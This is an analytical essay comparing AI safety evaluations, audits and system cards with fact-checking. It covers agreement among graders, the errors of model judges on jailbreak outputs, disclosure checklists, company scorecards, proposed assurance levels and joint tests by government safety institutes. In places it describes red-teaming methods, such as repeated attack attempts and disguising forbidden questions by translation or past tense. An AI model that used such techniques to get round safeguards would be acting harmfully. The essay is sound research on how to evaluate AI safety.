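Some of the figures are kappa and others are Krippendorff's alpha, and the items being rated differ even more than the statistics. The clinicians and the freelance fact-checkers are the easiest to compare, because both groups worked in threes and chose among four options. All three clinicians agreed in 75% of cases, and all three fact-checkers in 49%. But the clinicians had everything they needed in the transcript, whereas the fact-checkers had to find their own evidence and decide what each article's central claim was. An auditor who checks a developer's claims against scattered company records works much like the fact-checkers did.

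Some of the red-team agreement figures in the table are higher than the fact-checkers' and some are lower, which is evidence against the idea that grading AI outputs is naturally more or less objective than rating politicians. Finding out which task is harder would require the same people to do both, using equally detailed rubrics.

Agreement also varies with the model under test. The 17 red-teamers' alpha was 0.82 on GPT-4o's responses but only 0.53 on Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Across all models, they disagreed most often over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless but engaged reply. If a model rarely produces anything worse than these, that alone can lower its alpha. An auditor therefore can't assume that graders who were reliable on one company's model will be reliable on another's.

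### Model judges and the direction of their errors

People can't read every output of a large automated test, so researchers usually have a model grade the outputs and people grade a sample to check the model's grades. Besides *EUDAIMONIA*, studies that include such a check are *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), on answers in English and Chinese; *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), on safety training; *SARSteer* (2025), on models that accept audio; *IndicSafe* (2026), on South Asian languages; and *MHSafeEval* (2026), on simulated counselling.

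| Study | Outputs | Same grade | Kappa | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 | – | 0.86 | – |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93% | 0.86 | 13 missed harms, 1 false alarm |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 0.81 | 3 missed harms, 43 false alarms |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 87% | 0.71 | – |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | – | 0.64 | – |
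| *MHSafeEval* | 100 | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 | – |

The 0.86 for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* follows from its published counts. Most of these kappas look reasonably high, and in *EUDAIMONIA* the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But several samples contained far more harmful outputs than a normal test would, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

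The kind of error a judge makes matters more to an auditor than its kappa. The judges in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and *SARSteer* have similar kappas, but the first misses harm and the second exaggerates it. The *SARSteer* judge flagged 226 of the 500 outputs as unsafe, while people flagged 186.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes its harm rates as "mild under-estimates", but "mild" may understate the error. People found 13 harmful responses among the 100 that the judge had passed. If the judge flagged 10% of a model's responses, and 13% of the ones it passed were also harmful, the true rate would be about 22%, more than double the reported one.

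Bentley and colleagues' model judges had a similar weakness. Four of them agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings (alphas of 0.77 to 0.82) as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. But they caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians had rated highly harmful.

Agreement also varies with the subject and the judge model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than at spotting problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

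*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. People graded 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models and found only 1,437 of them harmful, although one model judge had flagged them all. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Both findings cover only outputs that the first judge had flagged, so they are weak evidence of how well judges grade the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. They are still worrying for red-teaming, because an attack that keeps trying until a judge flags something will collect the judge's false alarms.

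Adding more model judges helped little, whereas combining judgments worked better for the fact-checkers. On some kinds of request, nearly all the model judges agreed on the wrong grade, and when all the other judges were wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Model judges seem to share too many of their errors, so an audit needs some human grades even if its model judges all agree.

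### The same outputs under eight graders

Wan and colleagues measured how much a failure rate changes when only the grader is different. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same 1,040 outputs to eight automated graders: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers trained to detect harmful content, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. The first author also labelled every output using a written rubric and found 48 harmful outputs (4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's).

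The eight automated graders' failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their agreement with the human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. All eight gave the same grade to 928 of the outputs. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that the author considered harmful.

An overall rate can also look right when most of the grader's flags are wrong. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 58 outputs and the author flagged 48, but only 13 were on both lists. The totals were close because the tool's 35 misses nearly offset its 45 false alarms. The tool agreed with the author on 92% of outputs, but its kappa was 0.21.

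Two of the graders even disagreed about which model was safer:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. The Moderation tool flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned weapons. The other six graders scored the two models within one percentage point of each other.

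Changing only the failure threshold made a similar difference. One version of GPT-4o scored each output from 1 to 5. The failure rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The human labels come from one person, so they can't be assumed correct. Another annotator might have been less inclined to treat fake news as a joke. Large differences were much more consistent across graders than small ones. Every grader found a second, stronger attack at least 58 percentage points more effective than the first. An auditor can be fairly confident in a gap of that size, but should regrade the outputs with a second judge before saying that a model with a 2% failure rate is safer than one with 4%.

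### When two failure rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing failure rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

One study they examine did not meet the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. But it gave its own attack 392 attempts per request and counted a success if any of them worked, while the rival got one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. The number of attempts could therefore explain the whole gap.

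Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 undisguised requests from another study to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a failure. The original study had made each request once and reported a failure rate of 31%. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The same 160 requests show how a test can break the second condition. They were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, yet they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the other nine would look unsafe even though its answers did not clearly violate the policy.

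Errors by the judge can make equally safe models look different. If a judge catches a share *c* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *w* of the harmless outputs, then on average:

reported failure rate = *c* × true failure rate + *w* × (1 − true failure rate)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless outputs. For the second model, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless outputs. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge grades both models and its overall accuracy is reported.

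False alarms matter most when a model rarely fails. The *SARSteer* judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless outputs. If that rate held everywhere, a model that produced no harmful outputs would still have a reported failure rate of about 14%. An auditor can correct for this by having people grade a random sample of both flagged and passed outputs from each model. The auditor should publish the raw rate next to the corrected one.

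Judge errors matter when a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, because the remaining 1% is smaller than many judges' error rates. Unless the auditor knows how often the judge errs on that particular model, the figure could reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's behavior.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some AI tests, such as tests of scientific knowledge, have an answer key, but the key can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and asked for numerical answers so that they wouldn't need a model judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

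The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model's answer was right in each of these cases. They also accepted more answers to two problems whose wording had left a convention unspecified.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked answers to six widely used sets of physics problems. In three of the sets, 148 of the 152 supposed errors they examined were the fault of the grader or the question. One grading program gave no credit for an answer that differed from the key only in how it wrote a square root. In another set, on condensed-matter physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% after the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

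To save effort, Ansari's team checked only the questions in four of the six sets on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked as failing, so they couldn't find answers that were wrongly passed. The risk of missing such answers is small with hard numerical problems, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong key by accident. It is much larger in red-teaming, because model judges often pass harmful outputs, and a developer will dispute failures but has no reason to dispute passes.

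An AI auditor therefore needs a correction procedure that catches mistaken passes as well as mistaken failures. For every failure that a developer disputes, the auditor could pick a pass at random and have both rechecked by someone who doesn't know the original grades or which result was disputed. If the answer key or rubric turns out to be wrong, the auditor should regrade every model's answer to that item, not just the complaining company's. PolitiFact explains its corrections and links to the old version, and an auditor could do the same, keeping the original grade beside the new one.

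## What AI audit reports and system cards disclose

A reader can question an auditor's prompts, thresholds or graders only if the report describes them. Several research teams have used checklists to record what AI reports include and omit. These studies measure disclosure rather than quality, since how fully a developer describes a test doesn't show how good the test is. They are still the closest thing in AI to IFCN's assessments of fact-checkers. One team has also published how often its scorers agreed.

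### Twenty reports scored on nine items

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, on tests of frontier AI models. Developers wrote 13 of them, including OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. Outside evaluators wrote the other seven. Three came from the non-profit METR, three from government AI safety institutes and one from Apollo Research.

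The team built its checklist from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. Each report got 0 for leaving an item out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it comprehensively. A report whose writers stated that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would earn full marks for review. The table gives the average for each of the two kinds of report, calculated from the team's published scores.

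| Item | Developers (13) | Outside evaluators (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Assumptions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Limitations | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Who the evaluators are | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| What they tested | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| How they tested it | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Access and resources | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Selection, pay and conflicts of interest | 0.2 | 0 |
| Review, contacts and corrections | 0.9 | 1.4 |
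| All nine items | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The outside evaluators were more open than the developers about their reasons and limitations. The overall gap is small, though, and much of it comes from Mistral's and DeepSeek's reports, which scored almost nothing. Without those two, the developers' average is 0.9.

None of the seven outside reports earned any points for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid or whether they had conflicts of interest. This omission matters most in outside reports, because readers already know who pays a developer's own staff. Three developers' reports scored points on this item, but they mostly described the terms for people who took the tests to provide a human comparison, not the terms for the evaluators.

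Other omissions were almost as common:

- None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.
- Three gave the evaluators' background, although 12 mentioned their expertise.
- Four stated whether the report had gone through peer review or a quality check.
- Five offered the public a way to send feedback or corrections.
- Seven described the evaluators' access to the model or their time, computing power or other resources.

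The missing information about access makes many results hard to interpret. If a red team failed to get dangerous help from a model, the reader needs to know whether the team tried for two days or two months, and whether the developer had switched off the safeguards.

These scores also depend on judgement. More than half of the 180 are 1s, and the line between "minimal" and "comprehensive" resembles the line between "Half True" and "Mostly True". Fact-checkers disagree most in the middle of their scales, so a second team might well score many of these items differently. The published table gives one score per item and no measure of agreement between scorers. The zeros are more reliable, because scorers can more easily agree that something is missing than on how thoroughly a report covers it.

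Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. At the time, only two required or recommended that evaluators report their access and resources, and eight called for reporting on selection, pay or conflicts of interest.

### Three system cards on chemical and biological risk

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a narrower and more demanding checklist for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria concern the threat, how the test is built and graded, how testers get the model to do its best (elicitation), the results, the baseline for comparison and how the results are interpreted.

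Some of the criteria would improve fact-checking too. The developer should report how well any human graders agreed and, if a model graded the answers, whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other model judges. The developer should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, and state which results would have led to a different conclusion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's system card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time, so their results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

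For most tests, two analysts separately compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, nearly always by consensus and otherwise by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card, because of a lack of time. The companies' safety teams could object before the researchers finalised the results.

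This procedure is much like PolitiFact's, except that the first two ratings are independent and the reasons for each rating are public. But Reed and colleagues do not report how often the analysts disagreed. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they presumably shared an understanding of each criterion that a newcomer would lack. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could reach different judgements with the same rubric.

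Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human or automated grading, which leaves 23 to score. Eight of these were each fully met by at least one card, and another eight were met only partly. No card met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

No single test came close to the best practice across the three cards. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's card and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

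The companies could improve their reports by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Human scores change how readers interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, on six tests. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, however, because they took a harder version of the test.

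Anthropic's card includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. The card gives no example questions, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. But readers can use the number of questions to estimate how precise a score is. A score of 50%, for example, would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* attributes this partly to the rush before a launch. A team might plan ten runs of a test, lose some to technical faults and report the average of five because everyone else is ready to release the model. The essay proposes that a third party run the tests in system cards with a standard method. That would make scores from different cards comparable, though the method may handicap a model whose developer trained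 it to work with particular tools.

### Company scorecards as rating scales

Researchers also rate whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. Seven companies submitted a report covering all 100. The researchers collected public information about the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

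Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team doesn't give a kappa, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage. If each scorer awarded points at that rate, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.75. This is close to the figure for the clinicians who graded chatbots' responses about suicide, and far above the freelance fact-checkers' 0.38. Each indicator comes with notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good disclosure, which helps scorers agree.

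Both scorers worked from the same file of evidence, however, so if the file was incomplete, they could agree on a zero that the company didn't deserve. For the six companies that sent no report, the team had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found relevant information that people had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check everything it found. The team used both sets of findings.

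The companies then saw their draft scores and had a week to send a first response. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the average final score of 40.7. Some of the increase came from newly published information, which the team hopes to encourage. But a reply stage mostly corrects scorers' errors that had lowered a company's score.

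The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The fall in 2025 is limited evidence of growing secrecy, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new that year, only nine were unchanged and the team had made several stricter. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it had submitted a report in 2024 and didn't in 2025. Changes on a single indicator are easier to interpret. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

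IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so a reader can't rule out that a model had already seen the questions. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its safeguard tests, either.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies much more on expert judgement. For the July edition, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers on the American college scale and averaged them.

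| | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 9 |
| Basis of the rating | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators, graded in six areas |
| Raters | Two per indicator | Panel of seven |
| Agreement | 89.4% before discussion | Individual grades are confidential |
| Companies' contribution | Own report and reply to draft scores | Survey answers |
| Highest score | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ |
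| Lowest score | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, F |

Because the individual grades are confidential, a reader of the scorecard can't tell whether the seven experts agreed on a C or split between B and D. This matters when a company's grade changes only slightly. According to the grades published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with an average of 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the seven experts count equally, one of them grading OpenAI a single step higher throughout would have added about 0.04 to the average and kept it at C+.

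Confidentiality may help the experts grade frankly, since some may have to deal with these companies in their other work. The institute could preserve that frankness by publishing the seven grades without names. It already publishes the experts' names and affiliations, so readers can take their known opinions into account. One of them, the computer scientist David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the index's website.

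The Transparency Index is easier to repeat than the AI Safety Index, but it gives disclosing water use the same weight as disclosing risk tests. The AI Safety Index relies on experts, who can give more weight to what matters, but nobody can reproduce their grades from the evidence. DeepSeek is in the middle group for transparency but gets an F for safety. An auditor could use yes-or-no items for facts, such as whether a company tested a model before using it internally, and put graded opinions in a separate part of the report.

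### Assurance levels and other proposed standards

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes as running from "limited" to "very high" assurance.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
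| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a company claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the model and read the company's summary of its own results. At AAL-2, the auditor could also inspect the original test records and interview the staff who decided what counted as a refusal. The auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had falsified the records or supplied a safer model than the one it sells.

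Assurance levels improve on fact-checkers' scales because they are separate from the verdict. PolitiFact's "False" looks the same whether it is based on an official document or on the speaker's failure to provide evidence. An AI auditor could write "supported, AAL-1" to tell readers both the conclusion and how much to rely on it. Many current reports omit the information about access that is needed to assign a level.

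The levels don't show whether a second auditor would reach the same conclusion, so a report would still need a measure of agreement between auditors. Auditors could also exaggerate their own level to please a client. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also propose that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

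Developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. Common minimum conditions could strengthen evaluators' position, because an evaluator could refuse bad terms knowing that its rivals would refuse them too. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, a network of independent evaluation organisations announced a new standard for such work as part of its public launch. Speakers at the launch came from METR, SecureBio, RAND and other organisations. A standard like this depends on evaluators keeping to it when a developer offers access on worse terms.

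Governments are also working on standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published best practices for third-party evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts' views on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

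How much evaluators should publish is still unsettled. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Participants in a discussion reported by Britain's AI Security Institute saw a tension between openness about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce harmful capabilities. They also did not settle how flexible a report template should be. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports third-party assessments to confirm safety claims and add independent methods, but only "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developers.

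The agreement among these proposals is less impressive because some of the same people are behind them. Stephen Casper and Anka Reuel, for example, co-wrote both *Audit Cards* and the proposal for assurance levels, and two of their co-authors on the latter spoke at the AI Evaluator Forum's launch. Even a standard that works as written can change little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, a law whose scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

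### A system card and a fact-check, item by item

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 is a good case to compare with a fact-check because an outside organisation, SecureBio, later tested the same ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory protocols. The equal scores suggest that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. When SecureBio tested both models with its recommended method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues.

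OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer per question, while SecureBio asked them to find all the correct answers, which is much harder. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. Sampling error is another possible explanation, but readers can't judge how likely it is because the card gives no confidence interval for this test.

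The table compares the card's virology result with PolitiFact's check of Nancy Pelosi's remark about Donald Trump's weight.

| | PolitiFact on Pelosi | OpenAI on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Trump is "morbidly obese" | o3 scores 59% on the virology test, the same as o1 |
| Selection rule | Five published questions, applied by reporters | OpenAI selects the tests for its own card |
| Evidence a reader can open | The White House physician's figures for height and weight | Scores and answer format, but no example question |
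| Access and limits | Public records | OpenAI controls the model, but doesn't fully describe elicitation |
| Raters and agreement | Three editors vote, with no published count | Multiple choice, so grading needs little judgement |
| Verdict scale | Six defined ratings | Percentage correct, with no stated result that would change the overall conclusion |
| Reply | PolitiFact must try to contact the speaker | OpenAI writes the card itself |
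| Editorial control | PolitiFact | OpenAI |
| Corrections | Notice and archived old version | Not among STREAM's criteria |

The system card is better in some respects. A percentage on a fixed set of questions is more precise than "False", and two people marking the same multiple-choice answers should get the same total. Unlike PolitiFact, OpenAI also gave human experts' scores for comparison, and Google DeepMind gave the number of questions and a confidence interval for its version of the test. Those two figures let readers judge how much of a difference between two models might be chance.

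But anyone can check PolitiFact's evidence with a calculator, whereas readers of the o3 card can't see any of the virology questions. Developers have good reasons to keep such questions private, since publishing them could help an attacker or let later models train on the answers. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example with the sensitive details removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 report on biological threats. For elicitation methods too sensitive to publish, they suggest giving the full details to an independent third party that can publicly confirm the testing followed best practice.

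The card's verdict is also less clear than PolitiFact's. Readers can't tell from a score of 59% whether the model is dangerous, and OpenAI did not state which combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, but not how they combine. Reed and colleagues want developers to publicly register beforehand an indicative set of results that would change their conclusion, while remaining free to revise their interpretation. That would prevent a developer from quietly moving the threshold after seeing the score.

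Editorial control is the most serious difference. Pelosi could not stop PolitiFact from publishing its check or choose which of her statements it examined. A developer decides which tests go into its system card and how to describe an outside evaluator's findings. The right of reply, which usually belongs to the subject of a check, therefore has to belong to the evaluator. The evaluator should be able to see what the card will say about its work and publish a response without the developer's permission.

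Under PolitiFact's rules, the later SecureBio results would justify an update rather than a correction, because OpenAI's 59% score was accurate for the format it used. A dated note beside the old score, linking to SecureBio's figures, would have warned readers that o3 was better at virology than the card had made it look.

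## Repeat tests and outside reviews of the same AI model

SecureBio and OpenAI used different answer formats to test o3, so their scores of 44% and 59% seemed contradictory to readers who didn't know about the difference. A second team can check a result by rerunning the same test, testing the same property in another way, or reviewing the developer's evidence without running any tests. A rerun is the closest AI counterpart to two fact-checkers judging one claim. It has an advantage over comparing PolitiFact with The Washington Post, because teams that get different scores can compare their code and the model's outputs to find the reason.

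### Rerunning the same test

The international network of government AI safety institutes held its first joint test in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short texts, some of which the text doesn't answer, to check whether the model invents an answer.

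| | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. After sharing their code and logs and reading the transcripts together, the teams found that the gap came from the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and from output parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text.

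GSM8K has clear right answers, and the teams were competent and met every week. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its score of 89.9%. But teams tend to look hardest for mistakes in the score that stands out, and only Singapore's score changed. If all three teams had used the same faulty parser, their scores would have matched and nobody would have looked for the error.

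The SQuAD gap arose instead because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts and the Americans spent extra time tuning theirs. None of the three scores is wrong, because each measures the model with a particular prompt. Which one matters depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model can't do something dangerous, the auditor needs the score from the best prompt anyone can find, since an attacker will look for it too. The basic prompts probably better indicate how often ordinary users will get an invented answer.

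*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's second exercise, which tested how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 handled harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results. Singapore also ran the English test three times and the Japanese one twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language.

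### Changing one setting at a time

The network's third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In its cybersecurity part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on two open models that attempted 119 security puzzles from two benchmarks, usually ten times each. The British, European and Australian teams began with a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time:

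- Adding instructions to the prompt had no significant effect on the success rate, and neither did taking away one of the agent's tools.
- Doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process made almost no difference, even though one model often ran into the limit.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and not the other. The teams suspect that the second model's other settings already capped its randomness.
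- The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference of all.

These results are compatible with the main lesson of the first exercise, that small differences in method can have a large impact, even though they seem to contradict it. The GSM8K gap came largely from a fault in reading answers, whereas most of these settings made no difference to whether an agent could solve a puzzle. A team can't know beforehand which settings will matter, so it has to record them all.

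Chance also had a large effect on the results. On the easier benchmark of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 45. A second team that tried each puzzle once could get a similar average but the opposite result on many individual puzzles. The uncertainty in the average shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five.

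In another part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private data, model judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a pass would have prevented some of these disagreements.

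Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters. The institutes wanted to study methods rather than rank products, but outsiders can't repeat a test on "Model A" or compare its score with the developer's own.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer joint test that Singapore and South Korea ran without the rest of the network. The two institutes agreed on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, such as processing refunds, and on the main criteria for judging them. Each then built its own testing software, and they deliberately kept the differences between the two versions. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe on every task.

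Agreement between two independently built tests is better evidence than agreement between a test and its identical rerun, because the same programming mistake is unlikely to occur in both independent tests. But if they disagree, the cause is harder to find, since the tests differ in many ways at once. A regulator should start with an exact rerun when checking a disputed score, and have someone build the test again when it wants to know whether a finding holds outside a particular set-up.

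Baek and colleagues also made grading easier to repeat. They split each task into 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria and made them factual where they could. For example, a grader checks whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". If an agent never sent the email, they marked the criterion as not applicable, because otherwise an agent that failed at everything would look perfectly safe. They also reported how often they did so.

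### Testing the same property in another way

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the products people use.

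In one test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 instead offered lawful criteria to apply equally to every tenant, and the grader marked this as a failure.

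OpenAI deserves some credit for this correction, because it helped a competitor. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models were safer. The grading mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, which is the kind of uneven error that Chouldechova and colleagues warned about.

The source of the questions can also favour one side. In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which red-teamers had got OpenAI's own models to break their instructions. Claude did best, but the conversations exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's models and may have missed Claude's. OpenAI warns against treating the comparison as exact.

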